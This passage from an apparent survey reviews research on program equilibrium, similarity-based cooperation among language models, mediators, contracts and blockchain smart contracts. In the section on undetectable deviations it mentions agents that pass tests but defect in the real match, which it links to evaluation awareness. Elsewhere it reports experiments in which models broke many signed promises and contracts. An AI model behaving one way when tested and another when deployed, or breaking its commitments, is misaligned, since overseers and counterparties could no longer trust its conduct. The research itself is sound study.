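The models' written reasoning explains much of this. Many treated 60% similarity as a 60% chance that the other agent would make the same move, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average, while defecting is worth 1 point, so they cooperated. The same calculation favors cooperating whenever similarity is above 50%.

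Kundu and colleagues checked this by changing the payoffs. When the payoff is 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for temptation, the break-even point falls to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it falls to 10%. Under these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold between 10% and 30%. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the calculation, with a sharp switch to cooperation at about 50% similarity.

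Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a new kind of equilibrium. Instead of assuming that the others will stay put, as in a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a change assumes that each of them will make the same change with probability b, the similarity score. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are in effect choosing one strategy for everybody, so they pick the one that is best for all of them. With the original payoffs, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/2. (For some games and some values of b, no such equilibrium exists.)

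### Why cooperate with something similar?

The reasoning is controversial and differs from that behind program equilibrium. In the threshold game, a player who submits a less cooperative policy changes the reported difference, and the opponent's policy reacts. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the score is already fixed when the model chooses, and defecting changes neither the score nor anything the other agent sees.

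Whether to cooperate then depends on which decision theory is right, which philosophers have long disputed. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Defecting causes nothing bad here, so a causal decision theorist defects even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action reveals. If a model that reasons as I do will probably make the same choice, then my cooperating is evidence that it will cooperate too, so I should cooperate.

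GPT-5.4 mini defected, reasoning causally that defecting is better whatever the other player does and that a similar agent would notice this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued one way and sometimes the other at the same level of similarity. The paper also cites Anthropic's evaluations of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. Most of the nine models tested here are relatively cheap, so stronger models may well cooperate more.

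Program equilibrium avoids this dispute because the designers choose the programs, and in their game the opponent's program responds to that choice. A designer who accepts only causal reasoning can still submit FairBot. The same designer would have a reason to replace a model that cooperates on evidential grounds with one that defects, if the replacement left the score unchanged.

### Scores based on coin tosses

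Some of the study's controls suggest that the models reacted partly to the word "similar". Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude always defected.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score came from. They used seven published tests, including one of expert academic knowledge and one of career interests. They also used scores based on coin tosses and die rolls. An outside process generated a random sequence for each agent, and the score was how often the two sequences matched, so it gave no information about either agent.

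The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated, although the prompt asked them to think hard about its importance. Of the models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the coins and dice as noise. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the random sequences matched completely. (People aren't immune to this. The paper mentions an experiment in which they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.)

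The last step was to use real scores. Five models took four of the tests, and the researchers measured similarity in two ways. One was a simple rate of agreement between the two models' answers. The other was a rating by one model after it had read the other's answers and explanations, without its own answers to compare them with. The models then played each other knowing only the resulting score. In the table, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for mutual cooperation:

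| Test | Average payoff, score from agreement | Average payoff, score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the bottom row, the models' answers to the academic questions differed so much that the agreement score led to almost constant defection. But when the models read each other's explanations, they judged each other to be very similar and mostly cooperated. The similarity score depends too heavily on who calculates it to be a reliable basis for trust.

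Adding a third player made cooperation harder. In a game where each player could contribute to a shared fund, Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. If two other players are each 50% likely to make the same choice as you, there is only a 25% chance that both will.

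### When the opponent can't see the change

A player could exploit all of these scores by submitting a model that gives the same test answers but defects in the game. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general theorem about this problem in the November 2026 paper where they also used a computer to check the theory of bounded proof search.

In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule determines which belief the program receives for each possible opponent. If the rule always puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, the game is the open-source prisoner's dilemma. If the belief is the same for every opponent, the programs learn nothing about each other and the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

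The theorem covers the cases in between. Say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with one that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, then the outcomes of program equilibria (without random choices of program) are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection:

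1. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other in equilibrium.
2. Row replaces its program with a lookalike that defects.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Row now gets the temptation payoff, which is more than the reward for mutual cooperation. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium.

Column needs information that would change if Row's move in this match changed. The theorem sets no condition on how much the players know about each other. Column might know who wrote Row's program, how long it is and every line except the one that sets the final move, and none of this would help.

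Tests often fail to show how a program will behave in the real match. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves on a set of test questions, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those questions and defects on everything else. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real match from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise when someone is testing them.

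### How much do programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues studied intermediate levels of transparency using the same eight programs and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their population simulation. Five of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and TitForTatBot. The other three choose their moves based on how the opponent would act against simple programs. For example, DBot does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot, while OBot cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

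They began with full transparency and let each player choose a program at random, with any probabilities. This game has infinitely many equilibria, but a finite list of "extreme" ones describes them all, much as a list of corners describes a polygon. There are 21:

- In 16, the programs always cooperate.
- In four, they always defect.
- In one, they both cooperate with probability 11/18, or about 61%.

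DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. It keeps DefectBot from outscoring the cooperators. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, so if the opponent chooses CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third, DefectBot averages 2, the same as the cooperators. If the opponent chose CooperateBot any more often, DefectBot would do better than they do. TitForTatBot can replace DupocBot some of the time, since it also defects against DefectBot. But OBot exploits TitForTatBot, and DupocBot is the only one of the three cooperators that defects against OBot.

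The same holds for whole populations. None of the eight programs earns more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot itself does, whereas DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. All simulated populations reached full cooperation with the original programs, but only 97.5% did when the researchers added one program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against CupodBot.

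The researchers then reduced the transparency, so that each program has only probabilities for which program it is facing. It works out what it would do against each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, which the paper calls caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. With reduced transparency, even DupocBot can be exploited, because its belief about the opponent can be wrong.

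Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. The beliefs came from two kinds of resemblance. In one, programs are easily confused if they make the same moves against the same opponents. In the other, they are easily confused if their code looks alike. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

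| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation rose abruptly with transparency. With behavioural resemblance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but a fully cooperative equilibrium also appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The other caution levels had similar jumps. In a few narrow ranges below the threshold, populations cycled among several programs and cooperated about 20% of the time.

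The researchers proved how each pair of programs plays and then calculated how the populations would change, so the experiment involved no learning. They also supplied the programs' beliefs about their opponents, so the programs didn't have to work out what their opponents were like.

Another reason the change is abrupt is that all eight programs make a yes-or-no decision at the same fixed probability threshold. Agents with different levels of caution, or agents that adjusted gradually, would presumably switch more smoothly. The figure of 0.48 describes these eight programs, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a real system.

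The thresholds also depend on two matches that nobody has been able to settle, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, another of the eight programs. Both opponents simulate DupocBot against DefectBot, and cooperate with DupocBot because it defects in that simulation. To prove that they will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot. The thresholds assume that those proofs don't fit within the budget. If they fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between.

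Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to increase cooperation among advanced language models too. They suggest that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, could identify the features that let one model predict another. They haven't tested this, and Kundu and colleagues' results support it only weakly, because several of their models responded to numbers that contained no information.

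### Information that players would rather keep private

So far the hidden information has been about how a program will act. Players can also have private information about their own situation, which they may be reluctant to share even when sharing would help. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

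For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2, so war is worth 0.7 to a strong Country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. If Country 1 is 90% sure that its opponent is weak, its best offer is 0.1. A weak opponent accepts this and a strong one fights, so Country 1 averages 0.82, compared with 0.3 if it offered the 0.7 that a strong opponent would demand. The war with a strong opponent happens even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split, such as 0.2 for Country 1 and 0.8 for Country 2.

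Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then exploit in a sneak attack. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspections, and the war goes ahead.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has made a matching commitment to offer the fair split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, Country 1 learns nothing.

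DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. The equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that give each player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they could expect if the others punished them. These include the payoffs of every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the equilibrium they construct, players reveal their information only to those who have made the agreed commitment. If someone deviates, the others still share information among themselves but hide it from the deviator, since the punishment may work only if the deviator doesn't know it.

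An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges didn't allow such disclosure, so it covered only agreements in which nobody would gain by lying about their private facts. With disclosure, players can withhold facts but can't fake them, since the inspectors, for example, see the real army. Software agents would need some equivalent of an inspection, and access to an agent's code wouldn't provide one if the facts were about the world outside the code.

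The commitments in the theorem recognise each other by exact identity, so they are as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version in which programs simulate each other, based on the ε-grounded FairBot. They adapted FairBot so that the programs still halt with more than two players and can cooperate when doing so depends on each other's private information. This version achieves only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain a small amount by switching programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the abilities it requires were out of reach for the systems of the time, and offer their results as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate without a mediator.

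## Experiments that give language models contracts or mediators

DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs must inspect one another because nobody else enforces the players' promises. If both players trust an outsider, they can make conditional commitments and still keep their code private. The outsider might be a mediator, who moves on behalf of any player who asks, or an enforcer, who collects payments the players agreed to in a contract. In 2026 several groups of researchers gave language models these options and measured how the models used them.

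### A mediator in one round

Suppose a mediator announces this rule before Row and Column move:

> If both players delegate to the mediator, cooperate for both. If only one does, defect for that player.

Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
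| Row delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

These are the same payoffs as in the table for CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot, with delegation in CliqueBot's place. Delegating commits a player to cooperate only if the other player also delegates. It never gives a lower payoff than either of the other two moves, and it gives a higher payoff than both when the other player delegates too.

CliqueBot compares its source code with its opponent's, so a stray space can prevent cooperation. The mediator only has to count who has delegated, but both players must trust it to follow the announced rule and must be able to hand over their moves. They still read one short program, though it is the mediator's rather than the opponent's.

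### A contract in one round

A contract leaves the moves alone and changes the payoffs. Suppose Row and Column can sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other player 3 points, and that it takes effect only if both sign. Once it is in force, the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The contract binds Row only if Column signs it too. Once both have signed, cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does, because the enforcer makes a defector pay compensation. This only works if the players have something of value that the enforcer can transfer from one to the other.

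The players still have to choose among many possible deals. They could raise the penalty to 4 points and add a clause that Row gives Column 1.5 points whenever both cooperate. Row would then get 1.5 and Column 4.5. Both would still cooperate, because a lone defector would get only 1. Row would still sign, because mutual defection would also give it only 1.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied contracts for agents that learn by trial and error. They proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which the players' plans remain best responses at every later stage) is socially optimal. This result is stronger than the folk theorem for programs, which also allows mutual defection. But the payoffs can be very unequal.

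### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators and contracts with two more familiar supports for cooperation, repetition and reputation. They used four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
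- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of players three times.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing each other again after each round. Under reputation, models changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed them the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

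For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and one of the most popular took effect. Finally, each model chose whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. The researchers note that without the vote, players choosing among several similar proposals would face a severe coordination problem. Two players who delegated to different mediators might fail to cooperate, just as two CliqueBots do when their code differs only in spacing.

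In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the cooperation rate follows directly from the average payoff. The last two columns cover all four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | After selection | Gain from cooperation, all games | After selection |
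|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 98% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | – | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 36% | – | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

"Selection" here means that the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more than average. (They couldn't do this for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a changing series of partners.)

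Tewolde and colleagues also proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. The gaps in the table therefore come from how well the models used each mechanism.

### Why the models cooperated

Without a mechanism, nearly all the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, and the others almost always defected. With a mechanism, they mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium reasoning. The same reasoning that leads a model to defect in the ordinary game now leads it to cooperate, because a good mediator makes delegating at least as good as any other move, and a good contract does the same for cooperating. Choosing a program is harder, since no program is best against every opponent.

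The models were also fairly good at designing the rules. The prisoner's dilemma has only four possible mediators, because each must choose one move for a lone delegator and one for two delegators. Only the mediator in the first example, which cooperates for two and defects for one, makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In that game and the trust game, the models proposed a working mediator in 80–89% of cases. This is some evidence that models can write a conditional commitment without copying a strategy, but the researchers had supplied the idea of a condition by asking for a separate instruction for each number of delegators.

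GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best move but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". These failures explain most of the gap between mediation and contracts across the four games.

They also explain that selection helped so much because more players used the mechanisms correctly as the weaker models became rarer. This result matters because the same selection wiped out cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But the researchers selected among six general-purpose models, none built to exploit a mediator or a contract, and they leave agents built for that purpose to future work.

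Repetition did almost as well after selection, without an enforcer. Agents that expect to meet again may have little need for mediators, contracts or access to source code.

### Contracts that models negotiate for themselves

The contracts in CoopEval are short lists of payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models bargain in conversation over more complicated terms. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a board game for two players, Red and Blue, who cross a four-by-four grid of coloured tiles. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green goal tile. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip.

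The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them both players can finish alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the other 40, which the researchers call asymmetric, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's future moves but can break the promise when the time comes. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-30B, each played against a copy of itself with instructions to be selfish. Without contracts, they broke 32% of these promises on average. Haiku broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

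The researchers then allowed up to eight turns of negotiation before play, with three kinds of contract:

1. **Tile contract in code.** The players agree on which tiles each will pay for. Another language model, the judge, turns their conversation into a structured list, and both players confirm it. The software then transfers the chips automatically. A player who has promised a chip but has run out scores zero.
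2. **Tile contract in words.** The conversation itself is the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
3. **Points contract.** Each player promises the other up to 20 points if they reach the goal themselves. The software deducts the points at the end.

The models reached agreement 86% of the time. The results, averaged over the six models, were:

| Contract | Agreement reached | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players finish | Both do better than alone (asymmetric boards) |
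|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Tiles, in code | 80% | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Tiles, in words | 87% | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 92% | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Only the coded tile contract clearly raised the joint score. The contract in words did poorly because most contracts were incomplete, not because of the judge, which made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, the players needed four chips from each other in total, but the average contract of either kind covered about 2.6 tiles. The players had to arrange the rest during the game. With a contract in words, they made about half as many further deals, often reasoning that the contract already covered their needs.

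Contracts also helped less when players could swap chips on the spot. The coded tile contract then raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%, presumably because an immediate swap doesn't depend on a promise that a player could break.

### Unequal bargaining

The last column of the table is the most discouraging. With the points contract, both players gained on only 10% of the asymmetric boards, even though the contract allows deals that benefit both. Suppose Red can take the shortest route alone, for a score of 70, and Blue needs one red chip to do the same. Giving up that chip lowers Red's score by 5 points and raises Blue's from 0 to 75. If Blue transfers 12 points to Red in return, Red ends with 77 and Blue with 63.

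GPT-4.1 signed a points contract every time, but its two copies never both gained on an asymmetric board. One likely reason is that a points contract rewards help without requiring it. Red still has to promise the chip separately, and the models broke 30% of such promises under points contracts, only slightly fewer than without them.

The coded tile contract guarantees the chips, but Red bargained badly for them. Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. To profit, Red has to find a new route over blue tiles, get Blue to supply the chips for them, and save its own chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to plan the route and the contract together. In 49% of cases, the two players agreed to cover equal numbers of tiles.

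The terms were more unequal when copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, chips and best route during the negotiation. On asymmetric boards, Red secured a net promise of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 without this information. A contract enforces whatever deal the players agree to, so, like program equilibrium, it doesn't solve the problem of choosing among deals.

### What the enforcer adds

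Enforcement mattered most when a reliable model was paired with an unreliable one. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept 6 of its 102 promises. It finished with GPT-4.1's help and then stopped cooperating. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the coded tile contract, both did better, averaging 65.2 and 48.5 points respectively.

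Language models may break agreements they have signed if nothing enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with nothing to stop a breach. The models defected against cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, cut this to 2.8–13.1%, but the models also earned significantly less.

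The form of enforcement matters too. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods for 200 rounds as traders that always cheated gradually joined. The models' average total was 1,556 points with a mediator that carried out trades for both sides, 1,209 when they could only talk, and 1,130 with contracts. Traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty for doing so. Many other traders never signed, and the number of trades fell by more than three-quarters. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that contracts do less well when they are slow to arrange and players can still choose to break them.

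### The debt to program equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues credit the idea of a mediator to a 2009 paper by Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer. They cite Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, *Program Equilibrium*, only in a list of mechanisms that future versions of the benchmark could include. They knew the literature, since Vincent Conitzer co-authored both CoopEval and the work on simulation-based program equilibria.

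Wyse and colleagues trace their contracts to the work of Christoffersen and colleagues and to 1990s research on commitments between software agents. They cite nothing on program equilibrium, although one of them, Max Kleiman-Weiner, also co-wrote the study in which language models read each other's programs. They cite Ken Binmore only for his work on fairness and bargaining.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a method closer to the proof-based programs. An enforcer lets an agent act only after the agent supplies a computer-checkable proof that the action respects the contract, so neither side has to inspect the other's agent. The paper cites Tennenholtz (2004) as related work, but its method builds on an older technique for checking untrusted software.

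CoopEval shows that selfish models will cooperate in a single round if a reliable outsider enforces the terms, which is the outcome that mutual code reading was meant to produce. CoopEval didn't include code reading, so it's unknown whether the same models would have cooperated more or less by reading each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment doesn't answer this, because it used different models and let them respond to past moves. In both CoopEval and CT-Bench, the researchers' own software enforced the terms, and it never cheated or favoured one side. Neither experiment tested the case program equilibrium was meant for, in which the players have no such outsider.

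## Existing systems whose rules the other side can read

In the experiments with mediators and contracts, the researchers' own software held the stakes and carried out the terms. Public blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers, do something similar for strangers without putting any one party in charge. Some, such as Ethereum, also let people store programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out according to rules that anyone can read. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), a paper about another kind of equilibrium, remarks that program equilibrium is increasingly relevant because these contracts "can look at each other".

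The theorems assume that each side's rule is visible, binding and able to depend on the other side's. Researchers have suggested that price-matching promises, pricing algorithms and national constitutions at least partly fit this description.

### What one contract can learn about another

Developers usually write a smart contract in a language such as Solidity and compile it into bytecode. Once the bytecode is on the blockchain, every user can see it and nobody can change it (*Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic*, 2026). According to *A Framework for Programmability in Digital Currency* (2023), one Ethereum contract can call another, use the result, and select at run time which data to consult. On Solana, a rival blockchain, users have to list in advance the data that a program will touch, which makes it harder to write a contract that can work with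 ones nobody has written yet. Calling a contract is a way of simulating it, with the usual problem that two contracts that each called the other before moving would never finish, so the network would cut them off.

Ethereum contracts can compare code without running it. The EXTCODEHASH instruction returns a short fingerprint of another contract's bytecode, and any change to the bytecode changes the fingerprint. One use, described in *EXTCODEHASH opcode* (JL, 2019), is to check whether another contract's code is on a list of permitted versions. That document copies the Ethereum proposal for use on the Rootstock blockchain. The instruction dates from Ethereum's Constantinople upgrade, and the Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-1052 EXTCODEHASH* includes tests of it for a later upgrade.

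Row could therefore put its stake in a contract that makes a cooperative payment only if the contract holding Column's stake has the same fingerprint as its own. Such a contract would be a CliqueBot that controls money. Unlike Howard's BASIC program, it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because it can look up its own fingerprint with the same instruction. But it is just as sensitive to trivial differences in the code.

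A matching fingerprint also guarantees less than matching code does in the theory. Two contracts with identical code can behave differently because they store different data. According to *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019), developers often use a "proxy" because nobody can repair a faulty contract. The proxy passes requests on to a second contract and can later switch to a new one, so its behaviour can change while its fingerprint stays the same. Anyone relying on the code would have to check the stored data and every other contract that the proxy depends on.

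Working systems use checks of this kind for simpler purposes. *EVM Object Format (EOF)*, a developers' discussion, points out that ERC-721, a widely used standard for digital tokens, relies on contracts being able to check whether a recipient's account contains code. This check guards against a common mistake in transfers. In *EOF proposal*, Ethereum developers debated whether a new contract format should prevent contracts from reading each other's code, although a later version, *EOF "Option D" Summary*, keeps the relevant instructions. By contrast, *EIP-7784* (Pechersky, 2024) proposes adding an instruction that finds a contract from its fingerprint.

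So for payments on the blockchain itself, a contract can be visible, binding (if it isn't a proxy) and conditional on another contract's code. But nobody seems to have deployed one that reads another party's code to decide whether to cooperate with it. The designers of these instructions wanted to prevent errors and recognise approved software, and they don't appear to have drawn on program equilibrium.

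### A prisoner's dilemma with deposits

Players can get much of the benefit without inspecting any code except that of one shared contract. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, a paper for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, propose a protocol for any two-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma it could work like this:

1. Row and Column each put a deposit of 3 points into the contract.
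2. The contract publicly recommends that both cooperate.
3. They play the game.
4. Each tells the contract whether the other followed the recommendation. If Row reports that Column didn't, the contract destroys Column's deposit. Otherwise, Column gets it back. The same applies to Column's report about Row.

The size of the deposit comes from a formula: the highest payoff the player could get in the game, minus the lowest payoff the contract might recommend for them, plus 1. Here that is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. If both players report honestly, the payoffs become:

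| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. A player's report in step 4 affects only the other's deposit, so the protocol depends on players being honest when they have no financial reason to lie or tell the truth.

Row and Column have to make these reports because the contract has no access to what they do outside the blockchain. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, calls this the fundamental challenge for such contracts. A contract that pays out if it rains next Thursday, for example, needs somebody to supply the weather report. Gans works out how the cost of checking limits what people can agree on. Suppose that it costs Alice 2 to do what she promised and 1 to prove it when Bob checks, and that she owes 5 in damages if Bob shows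 that she didn't do it. Keeping her promise then saves her 4 each time Bob checks (5 in damages minus 1 for the proof), so he has to check at least half the time for it to be worth the 2 she spends. If each check costs Bob 1, the agreement has to be valuable enough to cover an extra 0.5 on average. A blockchain lowers these costs for events that it records itself, such as payments, but lowers them much less for the delivery of goods.

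Hubáček and Yeo's contract can also recommend different moves at random, which lets players coordinate in games where one of them has to give way. Their example is a version of chicken in which both drivers get 6 if they both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A trusted adviser who privately tells each driver what to do can get them at most 5.25 each on average, if both get the same average payoff and neither can gain by ignoring the advice. With deposits of 2, the contract can recommend that both swerve, because a driver who goes straight gets 7 but loses the deposit, which leaves 5 instead of 6.

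The deposits make extortion possible. Row's report decides whether Column gets its deposit back, so Row could deploy a second contract that commits Row to an unfavourable report unless Column pays. Hubáček and Yeo point out that software can't reliably detect such an attack, because the second contract is technically valid and might look like an ordinary financial product. They assume instead that the players have known identities and can go to court, so although the protocol itself needs no trusted outsider, the defence against its abuse relies partly on a legal system. They also show that a victim who starts with as much money as the extortioner can always make an effective counter-threat. In a single round, the protocol is safe from extortion if every recommended outcome pays both players the same, as mutual cooperation does.

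### The advantage of going first

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs simultaneously, but contracts on a blockchain appear one after another, so later ones can respond to earlier ones. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) study this sequential case in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treating a contract as a way for players to give up some of their future options.

A binding rule that the other side can read can be used for extortion as well as cooperation. In the first example, Column can pay 1 to Row or refuse. If Column refuses, Row can either do nothing, which leaves both with 0, or cause an infinite loss to both. Row would do nothing, so Column refuses. But if Row first deploys a contract that commits it to causing the infinite loss unless Column pays, Column pays.

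One contract makes its owner a Stackelberg leader, who commits first while the other player responds. With two contracts, the first can depend on the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row could deploy a contract that cooperates only if Column's contract commits Column to cooperate. Column's best response is to deploy a contract with that commitment, and both get 3.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach don't consider contracts that choose at random, but these would let Row do better. Row's contract could cooperate slightly more than a third of the time if Column commits to always cooperating, and defect every time if Column doesn't. Column would accept because it would otherwise get at most 1, and Row would get close to the most unequal deal that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. The order of deployment would therefore settle which deal the players get, with nearly all the gains going to whoever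 deploys first.

Finding the best contract can be very hard, because a player has to consider every contract that the others might deploy in response. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show how the difficulty depends on the number of contracts and on whether players can see all the earlier moves:

- With two contracts and all moves visible, there is a fast method. It works backwards from the end of the game and records which outcomes the first player can force by threatening the second with something worse.
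- With three contracts and all moves visible, they conjecture that the problem is NP-complete. It would then belong to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, although a proposed solution is easy to check.
- With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still.
- If some moves are hidden, the problem can be NP-complete with only one contract. A contract's choices can stand for the true-or-false inputs to a logic circuit, so finding the best contract can be as hard as finding inputs that make the circuit output "true".

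These results concern the hardest cases, and two people can still exchange simple promises. But the results make it doubtful that players in a large system of interacting contracts would find the equilibrium.

On real blockchains, the players don't fully control the order either. Block producers, who add users' instructions to the record, decide which goes first. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include staff of the Ethereum Foundation and the blockchain company Flashbots, explains how block producers profit from this. A trader submits a small program that commits them to buying something on set terms. The block producer can simulate the program before choosing its own move, and then insert a trade just before or just after the trader's. Sun and colleagues observe that one side's ability to simulate the other encourages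 cooperation but also makes the payoffs unequal.

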